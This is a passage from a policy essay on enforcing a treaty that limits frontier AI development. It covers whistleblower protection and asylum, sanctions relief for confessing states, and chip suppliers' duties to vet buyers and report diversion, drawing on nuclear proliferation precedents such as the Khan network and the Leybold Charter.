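It should work better for a company deceived by its own employees. Such a company has less guilt to admit and may want to show investigators that it was not part of the scheme. But the benefit goes to the company, so the employee who finds the problem may still need a separate reward or protection.

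### Protection from employers and governments

FDO dismissed Veerman, and only 42 years later did a Dutch authority find it plausible that his reporting was the reason. The chip bill would let an American employee in his position sue for his job back, his legal costs and twice his lost pay. It would also keep his name confidential, but only until a public case required the government to disclose it to the defendant. An informant who wanted permanent anonymity might therefore have to give up both the award and the chance to testify.

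California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier AI models from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would not help an electrician or a server salesman. The law also applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. That is 100 times the treaty limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, so a covert project could break such a treaty and stay well below California's threshold.

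None of this would help someone working on a secret project for his own government. Immunity would be worth little to him, because his government would punish him for reporting the project rather than for joining it. After Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome and Israel imprisoned him for 18 years. Hussein Kamel, on whose farm inspectors found the Iraqi memo, returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam Hussein promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days.

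Asylum is an obvious incentive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes extending it to a whistleblower's family, because the government could otherwise punish relatives who stayed behind. The paper also suggests that world leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. As a precedent, it cites the CIA director's 1973 order that his staff report any activities outside the agency's legal powers. A government that meant to cheat might make the declaration anyway, but its staff could then quote it to their superiors.

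A potential informant also needs a safe way to make contact. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted messages may not protect someone whose computer or office is under surveillance. They propose that a country send relevant employees, on a regular schedule, to a building that foreign inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify an informant by how long they stayed.

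Inspectors could use these visits to show an employee what his country had declared about his work and ask whether it was accurate. This would help people who suspect something but do not know enough to accuse anyone. An employee who was afraid of looking foolish, as Geiges was, could say that the declaration was wrong or that it left out his building.

Baker and colleagues think governments might accept such a scheme more readily than spying. They admit that a determined government could select loyal staff and tell each of them very little. A country could also leave the staff of a hidden site off the list. Inspectors might notice if a well-known researcher was missing, but probably not if a technician was. The visits would therefore be most useful for catching false declarations about known sites, while asylum and rewards would matter more for hidden ones.

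### What could a state gain by confessing?

Libya got much of what it wanted by confessing. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and North Korea said the West had tricked Libya into disarming. NATO was responding to Gaddafi's attacks on his own people, not to his old weapons programme. Even so, another leader might conclude that sanctions relief would not keep him in power.

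No AI agreement is in force, so there are no sanctions for breaking one. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions as a way of getting reluctant countries to join, and members could also use them against cheats. They could then lift the sanctions in stages as inspectors confirmed each part of a confession, much as the United States refused to offer Libya anything until it accepted verification.

Generous relief could backfire if governments built secret clusters in order to trade them away. A short period at the start of the agreement, when countries could declare forgotten or hidden chips without penalty, would carry less of this risk. After that, a country that confesses should end up no better off than if it had complied. This might not satisfy a leader like Gaddafi, who wanted to end his country's isolation, which had several causes. It would offer even less to the United States or China,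 which have little reason to fear sanctions.

### Suppliers who do not know

None of these offers would have led the machinists at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, to come forward, because they had no crime to confess and didn't know there was a project to expose. Rules for such suppliers have to rely on what the suppliers can see. The rules can require a firm to check who its customer is and to report an order that looks wrong, even if the firm doesn't know what the goods are for.

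The best-known precedent in the nuclear trade came from Leybold, a German firm with a bad record that had once employed Gotthard Lerch. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found Leybold equipment in Iraq. In 1992 the company adopted the Leybold Charter, which put preventing the spread of nuclear weapons ahead of its commercial interests. Leybold promised to refuse suspect orders even where the law allowed them, and began sharing suspicious enquiries with the German authorities.

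That last practice is important because a refusal alone may only send the buyer to another supplier. Leybold knew what a centrifuge programme needed, so it could recognise an enquiry that would have meant nothing to SCOPE. However, the charter was voluntary, Leybold adopted it only after a scandal, and it could not bind former employees such as Lerch or competitors willing to take the business.

American guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind", that is, not to avoid information that might reveal an illegal sale. SCOPE did roughly the opposite, since by its own account it never asked what its parts were for. A legal duty along those lines would have required SCOPE to ask who the final user was and why its consultant kept taking back the drawings. Tahir would no doubt have had answers, but false answers would have given investigators something to check.

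Chip sellers have an easier task than SCOPE did because they know what they are selling, but they may still prefer not to look closely at who is buying. A New York Times investigation found that Nvidia had repeatedly overlooked signs that its technology was reaching China, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

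Some of the rules already exist. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a congressional call to enforce a Biden-era rule that chipmakers check their customers properly. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would also have required exporters to promptly report any credible information that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. If the final version keeps that duty, the act will be close to a compulsory Leybold Charter for AI chips.

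A duty to report also needs an authority that acts on the reports it receives. The Dutch authorities had Veerman's report within weeks of Khan founding his laboratory, but it achieved very little. Bond and Lucas reported in *Why the Nvidia scandal is a national security issue* (2026) that by November 2026 the Trump administration was itself under scrutiny over how American chips had reached China.

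Too many reports can also be a problem. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and they file several million reports a year, partly because they face penalties for missing one but not for sending too many. A chip rule could reduce over-reporting by listing specific warning signs, such as a new company with no data centre ordering hundreds of servers, or a buyer who refuses to let the manufacturer install them. Like the banking rules, it could also protect companies from lawsuits over their reports and forbid them to warn the customer.

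The reports would be most useful if they all went to one office. A single odd order for a Dubai trading company would probably have meant little to the Malaysian police in 2002. An office that also knew about the aluminium tubes bought in Singapore and the furnace from Italy might have noticed that people connected with the same few Dubai firms were behind all three.
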